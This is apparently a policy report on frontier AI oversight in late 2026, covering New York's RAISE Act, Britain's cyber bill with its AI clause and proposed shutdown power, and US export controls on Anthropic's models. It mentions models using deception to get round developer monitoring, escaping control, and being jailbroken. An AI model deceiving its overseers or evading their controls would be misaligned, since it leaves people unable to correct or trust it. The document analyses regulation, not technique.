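The deadline is short, but the Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Only four kinds of event qualify:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

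A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

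This leaves out most of the attacks that worry banks. A $2 billion theft in which a criminal directed a model step by step would probably not qualify, because a human would have been overseeing the model. If a model acting alone stole $400 million, the loss would be too small. The Act also excludes falls in the value of shares, so a panic that cut a bank's market value by billions would not count toward the threshold. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November would probably not have been reportable either, because people were running them.

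The rule on stolen weights is the most surprising. The EU's Code gives a developer five days to report such a theft, but this part of New York's Act requires a developer to tell the office only if somebody is hurt or the theft leads to a catastrophe, even if the stolen model is the world's best at hacking. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach of Hugging Face either, unless its models had deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes.

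The duties that apply before an incident are more useful for cybersecurity. A developer must explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, and how it assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophic attack by a model acting alone. An official who read the frameworks closely could notice if one company guarded its weights far less carefully than the others.

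### What the office can do, and what it must leave to the Attorney General

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls DFS's authority to make and enforce rules broad, which is a fair description of its rulemaking power. The office may adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the Act, and may consider requiring more reporting or publication, such as information after an incident or copies of frameworks. It may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the 72-hour rule, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, no such standard existed when the amendment became law.

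The office's own enforcement powers are much narrower. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts for officials, and renew it every two years. They also pay a share of the cost of running the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the bill included this charge. If a developer fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, the office can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. For unpaid charges, the office can also impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

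Formally, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file with the office. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office accepts the statement without assessing whether the model is safe. A developer that failed to file for a year would owe the office daily fines totalling $365,000, and Wiley's lawyers think the Attorney General could also sue it.

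Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for the more serious failures by large developers: not publishing or sending a required document, not reporting an incident, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking the developer's own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

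For a company whose revenue is right at the threshold, the maximum fines work out as follows:

first violation: $1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue

each later violation: $3 million ÷ $500 million = 0.6% of annual revenue

The original bill's fines would have been 2% and 6% of the same revenue. Because the fines are fixed amounts, they are a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, or $3 million about every 43 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for such a company is 3% of its turnover. The Attorney General could sue over several violations at once, and a lawsuit might expose embarrassing internal documents, but the fines alone are unlikely to deter the largest developers.

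Neither agency has an express power under the Act to inspect a developer, test its models or delay a release. Wills defines supervision by two elements, access to non-public information and discretion to act on it. The office has some access and very little discretion. Its rules could improve its access, but a power to make rules on reporting and publication would be hard to read as a power to hold back a dangerous model.

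### Progress in setting up the office

Hochul first proposed the office in January 2026 as a central authority for digital safety in general, according to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026). Its full name is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman would be its first full-time employee, as deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

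The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A state spokesperson would not say what enforcement action a company might face for failing to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The office's first annual report, with anonymised information about incidents, is not due until January 2028.

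Attorney General Letitia James announced her own enforcement unit on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, would lead it and that hiring was under way. With weeks to go, both agencies were therefore still recruiting staff to read the reports and bring the cases.

### Why a financial regulator

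DFS's record suggests some reasons for New York's choice, which the Act's findings do not explain. DFS has regulated the cybersecurity of New York's financial firms since 2017 under Part 500, a rule that requires them to assess their risks, appoint someone to run security and generally report serious incidents within 72 hours. MultiState pointed out that the RAISE Act's reporting deadline resembles the usual practice for breaches.

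DFS has also updated the rule, adopting a major amendment in November 2023 and phasing in the new duties over two years (Data Science & Engineering Experts, *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook*, 2026). Firms had to start scanning automatically for vulnerabilities by May 2025. By November 2025 they needed multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for everyone using their systems. They certify their compliance every year, and the biggest firms have extra duties. DFS enforces the rule with fines, such as the $2 million that PayPal agreed to pay in 2025 after security failings exposed customers' Social Security numbers.

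The department was already considering how frontier models affect the companies it regulates. In September 2026 it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model could be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. It also has experience handling confidential reports and charging an industry for the cost of supervising it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

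Much of this experience is useful for checking a developer's internal security practices. Someone who has examined banks' security can tell whether too many employees have access to model weights, whether a company investigates incidents properly and whether it follows its written policy. Many of the same techniques protect a bank's customer records and a developer's weights.

Evaluating a model is a different job from checking compliance with Part 500, which is about whether a firm can keep intruders out. Part 500's requirements are mostly established good practice that an examiner can verify, such as whether multi-factor authentication is switched on. If a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, an official has to judge whether the test was hard enough, whether the testers gave the model enough time and good enough tools, and whether a slightly newer version would pass.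 AISI employs specialists to make these judgments, and bank examiners would not learn how to make them from Part 500.

New York's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University could partly make up for DFS's lack of technical judgement. Spangler (2026) reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that the centre will test frontier systems independently and train safety experts. Chip Dispatch says it has $55 million in donations and capital funding and will help the office review developers' frameworks. But the Act does not oblige developers to give the centre their unreleased models, or versions with the safeguards off, so without their cooperation it could test only what any customer can buy.

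### How California's law differs

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect a year earlier, on 1 January 2026. New York's legislators copied much of it, including both thresholds, the framework and the definition of an incident. The two laws differ mainly in who supervises developers and how quickly they must report incidents.

| | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
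|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office in DFS | Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation |
| Disclosure statement and fees | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protections | No | Yes |

The Attorney General brings the cases in both states. California splits the remaining work between existing agencies, while New York gives a regulator the power to make rules, which Davis Polk lists among the notable differences. The regulator can therefore tighten New York's reporting requirements without new legislation.

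California's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful than New York's shorter reporting deadline, since an employee can reveal a problem that the company does not consider an incident or would prefer to hide. James's office has publicised a portal for technology workers to report dangerous AI development, which helps, but the RAISE Act does not protect them from retaliation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which from the start of 2027 will also require independent audits of developers' compliance.

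### Regulating companies instead of models

Both state laws decide which developers they cover by how much computation went into training a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this is a mistake and that coverage should depend on characteristics of the company instead. For instance, a law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law often regulates this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

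Their main complaint is that training computation has become a poor guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. AISI saw a similar effect with Mythos Preview. Training computation does not measure that kind of gain. o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding, yet almost certainly used too little training computation to cross the 10^26 threshold.

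Computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data or to restart a failed run. States could count it differently, and a developer could adjust its count to stay just under the threshold. A company's total spending is harder to disguise. Supervising the whole company would also let officials examine risks that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

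The main objection is that a small company can produce a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American firms build them. That is a good reason to start with those firms, but models that can hack are getting cheaper, and the attackers in the NCSC's November findings were already using cheap open models. A spending threshold low enough to cover every capable developer would also cover many harmless ones.

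Under New York's Act, the full duties apply only to a developer with both a model above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so the Act can miss a company that lacks either one. Many of these duties concern the company's conduct, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would like, but a spending threshold would cover a well-funded start-up sooner than the revenue threshold does. Unlike the European Commission, New York's office cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

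### The risk that federal law overrides the Act

Eight days before Hochul signed the original bill, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too onerous, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026.

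An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress could override the RAISE Act with a federal statute, but had not done so by early December 2026. Otherwise, the task force would have to persuade a court that the Act conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. One likely argument is that forcing companies to publish their safety practices violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Alston & Bird thought a challenge was likely but its outcome was unclear. States already require similar disclosures about matters such as workplace safety, though the AI laws require companies to disclose more about their internal risk assessments.

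The White House argues that conflicting state laws would slow American companies down. An official told Spangler in September that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The argument has some merit, since a developer could now have to report one incident separately to California, New York and the European Union, each with its own deadline and definition. New York has tried to limit the conflict by copying California's wording and letting the office accept equivalent federal reports. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, governors themselves acknowledge that the federal government could do more than they can about the dangers of AI.

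The Act includes a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. For example, if judges struck down the requirement that developers publish their frameworks, the confidential reports to DFS might survive. The office would still hear from developers, but outside researchers would lose the published documents that let them check what a company had promised.

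## Britain's proposed powers over AI in its cyber security bill

Unlike New York, Britain has no law aimed at frontier developers. In October 2026, ministers instead proposed adding an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government wrote to protect services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. The clause could apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. Parliament was still considering the bill in early December.

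### The bill's basic design

The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill updates 2018 rules on the security of the computer systems behind essential services. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant cyberattacks in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes.

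Each sector has its own regulator. For example, Ofgem helps oversee energy companies, and the Information Commission oversees cloud companies. Operators of essential services must manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents. The bill extends similar duties to data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems.

A company would have to send a first notice with basic facts within 24 hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both would go to the regulator and the NCSC. A significant security breach could be reportable even if the service kept running. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to notify any customers the incident had probably harmed.

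Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical. As introduced, the bill allowed this if an incident in the supplier's own computer systems could disrupt an essential service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. This resembles the financial regime for critical suppliers, except that regulators could designate a company without waiting for the Treasury and could impose fines, which the financial regime lacks. The bill as introduced capped fines for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

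BAE Systems' *Key considerations ahead of the UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the bill would let ministers update the rules by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament each time.

### How a developer could come under the bill

It was unclear whether the bill already covered some AI products. By August 2026 Baroness Kidron had proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), she wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots.

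The bill could also cover a developer as a critical supplier. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives the example of an energy company that uses an AI model. Smith thinks the bill could cover the developer even if the energy company had built its own tool on a model with downloadable weights. The powers would be harder to apply in that case, since the developer might not know that the energy company existed.

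The bill might cover an AI developer as a data centre operator if it ran one in Britain, or as a managed service provider if its AI agents looked after a customer's network. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to exclude companies that sell or support software without continuing administrator access to the customer's systems. But an agent that installs patches by itself needs that kind of access, so the amendment would not have excluded its provider.

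All of these routes depend on what the developer does in Britain or for British customers. A company with no customers or data centres in Britain could build a model that is very good at hacking and not be covered by the bill as originally designed.

A developer that served hospitals, power companies and water companies might also have to deal with several regulators, few of which employ people who can evaluate a model. Clement-Jones proposed replacing them with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The office could hire one team of AI specialists, whom separate regulators would otherwise compete to hire from the same small pool. It might know less about how a power station or a hospital works, but his amendment would have required a plan for keeping that expertise.

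### The government's change of position

In early September the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, rejected peers' attempts to bring AI developers into the bill. There was a reasonable case for leaving them out, since the bill is mainly about organisations whose failure would interrupt a service. A regulator that checks a hospital's backups is poorly suited to judge whether a model is too good at hacking. Adding AI developers late in the bill's passage would also have left little time to consult them.

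On 4 September, however, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

By 12 October the government was openly considering changes to the bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage their own technology's risks. He said the government was looking at how organisations could report near misses, how to reduce AI risks that affect many organisations, and how to investigate AI incidents so that others could learn. He also announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident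 could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

The bill's reporting rules leave a gap for near misses. As it stood in August, the bill counted an event as an incident if it was capable of having an adverse effect, but it applied stricter tests of likelihood to decide whether a company had to report it. Suppose an AI agent got into a water company's control system and left without changing anything. The company might conclude that it had nothing to report, although other water companies would want to know how the agent got in. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, had proposed narrowing the definition of an incident to events that were *likely* to have an adverse effect. That would have spared companies some work, but by October ministers were considering the opposite.

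In the Cabinet Office's announcement, Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The measures he announced that day did not include a power to block such a release.

### What the AI clause would allow

The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. The powers Smith describes sound wider. Officials could inspect AI companies wherever they are, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions.

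The two descriptions are consistent if inspections and tests are ways of investigating an incident. If officials could also use these powers when no incident had occurred, Britain would have something much closer to the continuing oversight that Wills describes. Neither Telecompaper nor Smith describes a power to approve or delay a model's release.

The clause could make a large difference after an attack. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital, the bill as originally designed would let the regulator question the hospital and perhaps its suppliers. Under the clause, officials might also examine whether the developer's safeguards had blocked any of the criminal's requests and whether its staff had noticed the criminal's account. They could then have the developer test whether the model would still help with a similar attack.

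The clause's reach depends partly on whether officials could use it when the hospital had never bought anything from the developer. Smith explains the bill's reach over AI through its rules on critical suppliers. If the clause applied only to developers that regulators had designated as critical suppliers, it would leave out many of the attacks that the financial regime also fails to cover. If it applied to any model involved in an attack on an essential service, it would fill one of the largest gaps in British law on AI and hacking.

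The government plans to consult industry and then make secondary legislation, which is rules that ministers write under powers in an Act. These rules could cover details such as how quickly a developer must answer and who carries out the tests. Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but cannot amend it, so the consultation may be the best chance to change the details.

Telecompaper also reports a proposal to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British officials could therefore still share findings with the EU and the United States, where most frontier developers are based. They could not share them with Japan or Singapore, even though companies there use many of the same models.

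Peers were due to debate the AI clause on 26 October. They defeated the government twice that month, over regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Neither vote was about the AI clause, so it probably entered the bill. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even after the two houses agree on a text, officials may have to wait for the regulations before they can use the new powers.

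### The proposed emergency shutdown power

Some MPs and peers wanted powers to act during an emergency as well as investigate afterwards. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported in the spring that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs, including Conservatives, supported the plan, as did Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. The government did not endorse it. Peers took up the idea, and *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that they had called for emergency powers.

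Under Clement-Jones's version in the Lords, the Secretary of State could use the power only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Examples included large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The power would cover data centres and any AI system available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services.

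Regulations would have required companies to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure communication channel open for the government and rehearse regularly. Breaking these requirements could have meant up to two years in prison. The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Before restarting, companies would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The amendment would also have let the High Court review enforcement action and order compensation.

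Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, said a shutdown power would also help if the government had reason to believe that somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Clement-Jones's text would not clearly have allowed a shutdown in that case. It required a computer system to be compromised first, so it might not have covered a developer that was quietly training a dangerous model.

There is a good argument for some emergency power, because an AI agent moving through hospital networks could do serious damage in hours, while an investigation can take weeks. But shutting a British data centre would not stop a model running in Virginia, and it could cut off hospitals whose systems are in the same building. Ordering the developer to block certain users or functions would do less damage, if the developer obeyed. The compulsory rehearsals might have been the most useful part of the proposal,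 because they would have shown which services a shutdown would interrupt.

Part 4 of the bill might already partly serve the same purpose, because it lets the Secretary of State direct regulated companies for national security reasons. If regulators designated a developer as a critical supplier, ministers could perhaps direct it to restrict a dangerous model. They could not use this power on a developer outside the bill, and a company might not know how to comply quickly without the preparations that Clement-Jones wanted.

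### Whether the AI clause is too broad

Smith objects that the government proposed a very broad power at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, because the clause would give British officials new powers over an entire industry. MPs had another opportunity to examine it on 24 November, and companies can respond to the consultation on the regulations, but the broad power will already be law by then.

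Still, investigating after an incident is close to the minimum a government could do. Without the power to investigate, officials would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little, the EU's AI Office could follow up with formal requests, but AISI has no comparable power.

Other critics think the whole bill is too narrow. In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee said the bill would provide a useful baseline but that "its scope is limited", according to Martin. The committee wanted ministers to regulate more organisations and make sure regulators had enough resources to enforce the rules. The bill excludes most of the public sector, so a local council hit by an AI-assisted attack might have no duty under it to report the attack.

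Ministers have some reason to want flexibility, because AISI's results for Mythos Preview went out of date within months. But they could allow for new kinds of incident and still limit when officials may inspect a company, for example by requiring officials to identify the incident they are investigating and explain why they need each test. This would address much of Smith's complaint, and Parliament would not have to predict what the next model will do.

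### Enforcing the rules against foreign companies

Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its parent company is American, but its headquarters are in London, where British officials could question staff and visit offices. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, and an inspector sent from London would probably need their cooperation or help from the US authorities.

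Britain would find it harder to collect a fine than to impose one. If the bill's highest penalty applied to the AI clause, a company with a turnover of £36.5 billion could owe up to £1.46 billion. A developer with British customers and subsidiaries would have a lot to lose by refusing to pay. One that made little money in Britain could leave, and Britain would then have to ask a foreign court or government for help collecting the fine.

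Blocking a developer's models in Britain would hurt British defenders. Narayan reported that two government pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Smith mentions that somebody used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Criminals abroad would keep their access, as they would under a ban on serving banks.

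Smith also cites GovAI's study of delayed releases as evidence that regulation already limits Britain's access to AI. But the study found that the regulatory delays were mainly due to data protection law, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a power to investigate cyberattacks.

Officials would have the most influence over developers that want to sell to British hospitals, banks and government departments, and very little over the developer of a free model that British attackers had downloaded. Better ways of checking developers' claims remotely might help a little. Narayan said the government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could support independent verification of how companies develop and operate AI systems. Such verification is still an emerging field, so inspectors will depend for some time on what companies agree to show them.

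### The AI Security Institute's voluntary access

AISI already has access to some models before release, but developers decide whether to provide them. It has no enforcement powers, so it cannot fine developers or delay a release if its test results are alarming. In October Narayan said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

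He also said that British officials had worked for several weeks with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI. The talks ranged from a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland to meetings at the United Nations in New York. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Developers have reasons to cooperate with a tester that cannot punish them. AISI can find weaknesses that developers' own staff missed, and a favourable result may reassure customers. If the same results could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers might advise it to share less information or share it later. AISI could then learn less about new models at the time Britain gained the power to act on its findings.

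So far there is little sign that the proposal has made developers less cooperative. AISI published its tests of OpenAI's Astra models on 1 December, six weeks after the government tabled the AI clause. But OpenAI may have agreed to the tests earlier, and the clause was not yet in force, so this shows only that the proposal did not end cooperation immediately. In the EU, most of the leading developers signed a code that requires outside evaluation, knowing that the AI Office would soon be able to fine them. However, the EU is a much larger market than Britain, which gives developers a stronger reason to accept its rules.

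Britain could reduce the risk by giving enforcement to a different body and limiting what AISI may pass to it. A developer could then show AISI an unfinished model without handing evidence to the regulator. Air safety is similarly divided between the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which looks for the causes of a crash without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority, which enforces the rules. The government would still need to know if AISI found that a model was about to endanger essential services.

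A developer can withdraw voluntary access when officials most need to see a model. The US government can also influence what American companies share, whatever Parliament decides. A legal duty to provide a model after a serious incident would let Britain require access in those cases while leaving AISI's ordinary testing voluntary. It would not help officials examine a dangerous model before its release if the developer refused.

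## US federal testing, export controls and outside auditors

No US federal statute gives anyone the job of supervising AI developers. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to get Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models the same day. No authority in Britain, the EU or New York had done this by December. Officials normally use export controls to keep weapons and advanced chips away from foreign rivals. The rest of federal oversight is mainly a voluntary testing scheme and a short agreement between President Trump and six companies.

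### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute already allows it. This one is mainly about cyber security, and its section on developers applies to "covered frontier models". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines these models by their hacking ability, regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

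Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA defends civilian agencies and advises the operators of infrastructure such as power grids. The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director chooses the threshold after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

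Testing for hacking ability avoids the main weakness of the EU's and New York's computation thresholds, which is that they can miss a small but capable model. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for developers to tune a model to it and for attackers to learn what worries the government. But it also prevents a developer from working out for itself how the government would assess its model. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and many of the developer's staff would lack the security clearance to read them.

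A participating developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The order allows a longer wait before public release because it doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, though some reports, including one by PPC Land, describe the period as 30 days before public release. A draft from May gave the government up to 90 days, as Tech Policy Press noted.

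The NSA has a conflict of interest because it also breaks into foreign networks. For up to a month, it could study a model that finds flaws nobody else knows about, and it might prefer to exploit some of those flaws before anyone writes a patch. The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure but leaves agencies to define those limits.

Other parts of the order are meant to help defenders. CISA must make it easier for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches are most urgent. If it works, banks would do less of the triage on their own.

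The order gives no role by name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body with the most experience of testing models before release. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements in 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models. Under the order, the three lead agencies need only consult Commerce, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.

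CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump told agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about its independence after its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting directly to the White House could speed up the response to an alarming test result, but it could also expose the testers to pressure over whose models they describe as dangerous. An informal arrangement gives outsiders little chance of noticing such pressure.

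### What the disclaimer of licensing covers

The section on frontier models in Trump's order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Before the order appeared, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The order rejects that approach, under which the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it.

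The disclaimer only stops officials from reading a licensing power into that one section. A later clause preserves each department's existing legal authority, which for the Commerce Department included export controls. Another clause denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for 40 days. The developer's main protection is that it can decline to take part, though that protection looked less valuable within ten days of the signing.

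### How an export letter took two models off the market

On 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Usually the Commerce Department writes a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also send one company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, to tell it that a particular export needs a licence. In 2022 the department used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published a general rule. Deliberately breaking the controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

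The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter to Anthropic, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. The letter required the company to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Export law can apply to people inside the United States because it treats giving a foreigner controlled technology there as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export".

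In theory, the letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but an online service typically has a customer's email address and payment card details, and no reason to ask for a passport. Until a developer can check its users' nationality, a ban on foreign users has much the same effect as a ban on the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they now need such a check.

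The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. For years, the department had told cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server was generally not an export of that software. Anthropic may therefore have had a decent legal argument, but a lawsuit would probably have outlasted the controls.

Export controls also have a large gap because they generally do not apply to software and technology that a company has already published, including models whose weights anyone can download. A letter to a Chinese developer could not do much to affect what it releases in China. Export controls would therefore not have restricted most of the cheap open models that attackers were using in the autumn.

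### The government's reasons and the models' return

The government did not publish its letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said that the letter cited national security authorities and that the government was concerned about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against misuse.

If the reports were right, that was a serious concern, because Fable 5's safeguards were much of what kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had until then given only to selected organisations. But a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so restricting access by nationality was an odd remedy. Commerce probably chose it because export controls were the power it had.

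On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, to withdraw the controls, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said he based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic had worked with the department on a security review. Another developer could infer that cooperation helps, but not how effective its own safeguards would need to be.

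The episode did limited damage because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. If the same letter had arrived a year after launch, a British bank using the model to screen payments would have lost access to it without warning. British and EU rules on critical suppliers are meant to prepare banks for a supplier's failure, which in this case the supplier's own government would have caused.

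### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new family of models, GPT-5.6, only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the political risk firm Stratfor. Stratfor wrote that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration.

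In this case, OpenAI agreed to the limits at the government's request. A bank supervisor works in much the same way when it informally asks a bank to delay a product, and the bank usually complies because it knows what the supervisor could do next. OpenAI had just seen Commerce remove a competitor's products from the market in a day, so it could hardly have treated the request as ordinary advice. The limits were brief, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

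### Why analysts call the arrangement licensing

Commentators on the right and left concluded that the administration had in practice created a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that favours technological progress, described the order as involuntary preapproval of frontier models under a voluntary label. It treated the action against Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the government's framework voluntary "in name only". It also noted that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, about when the order's 60 days ran out, and declined to publish it.

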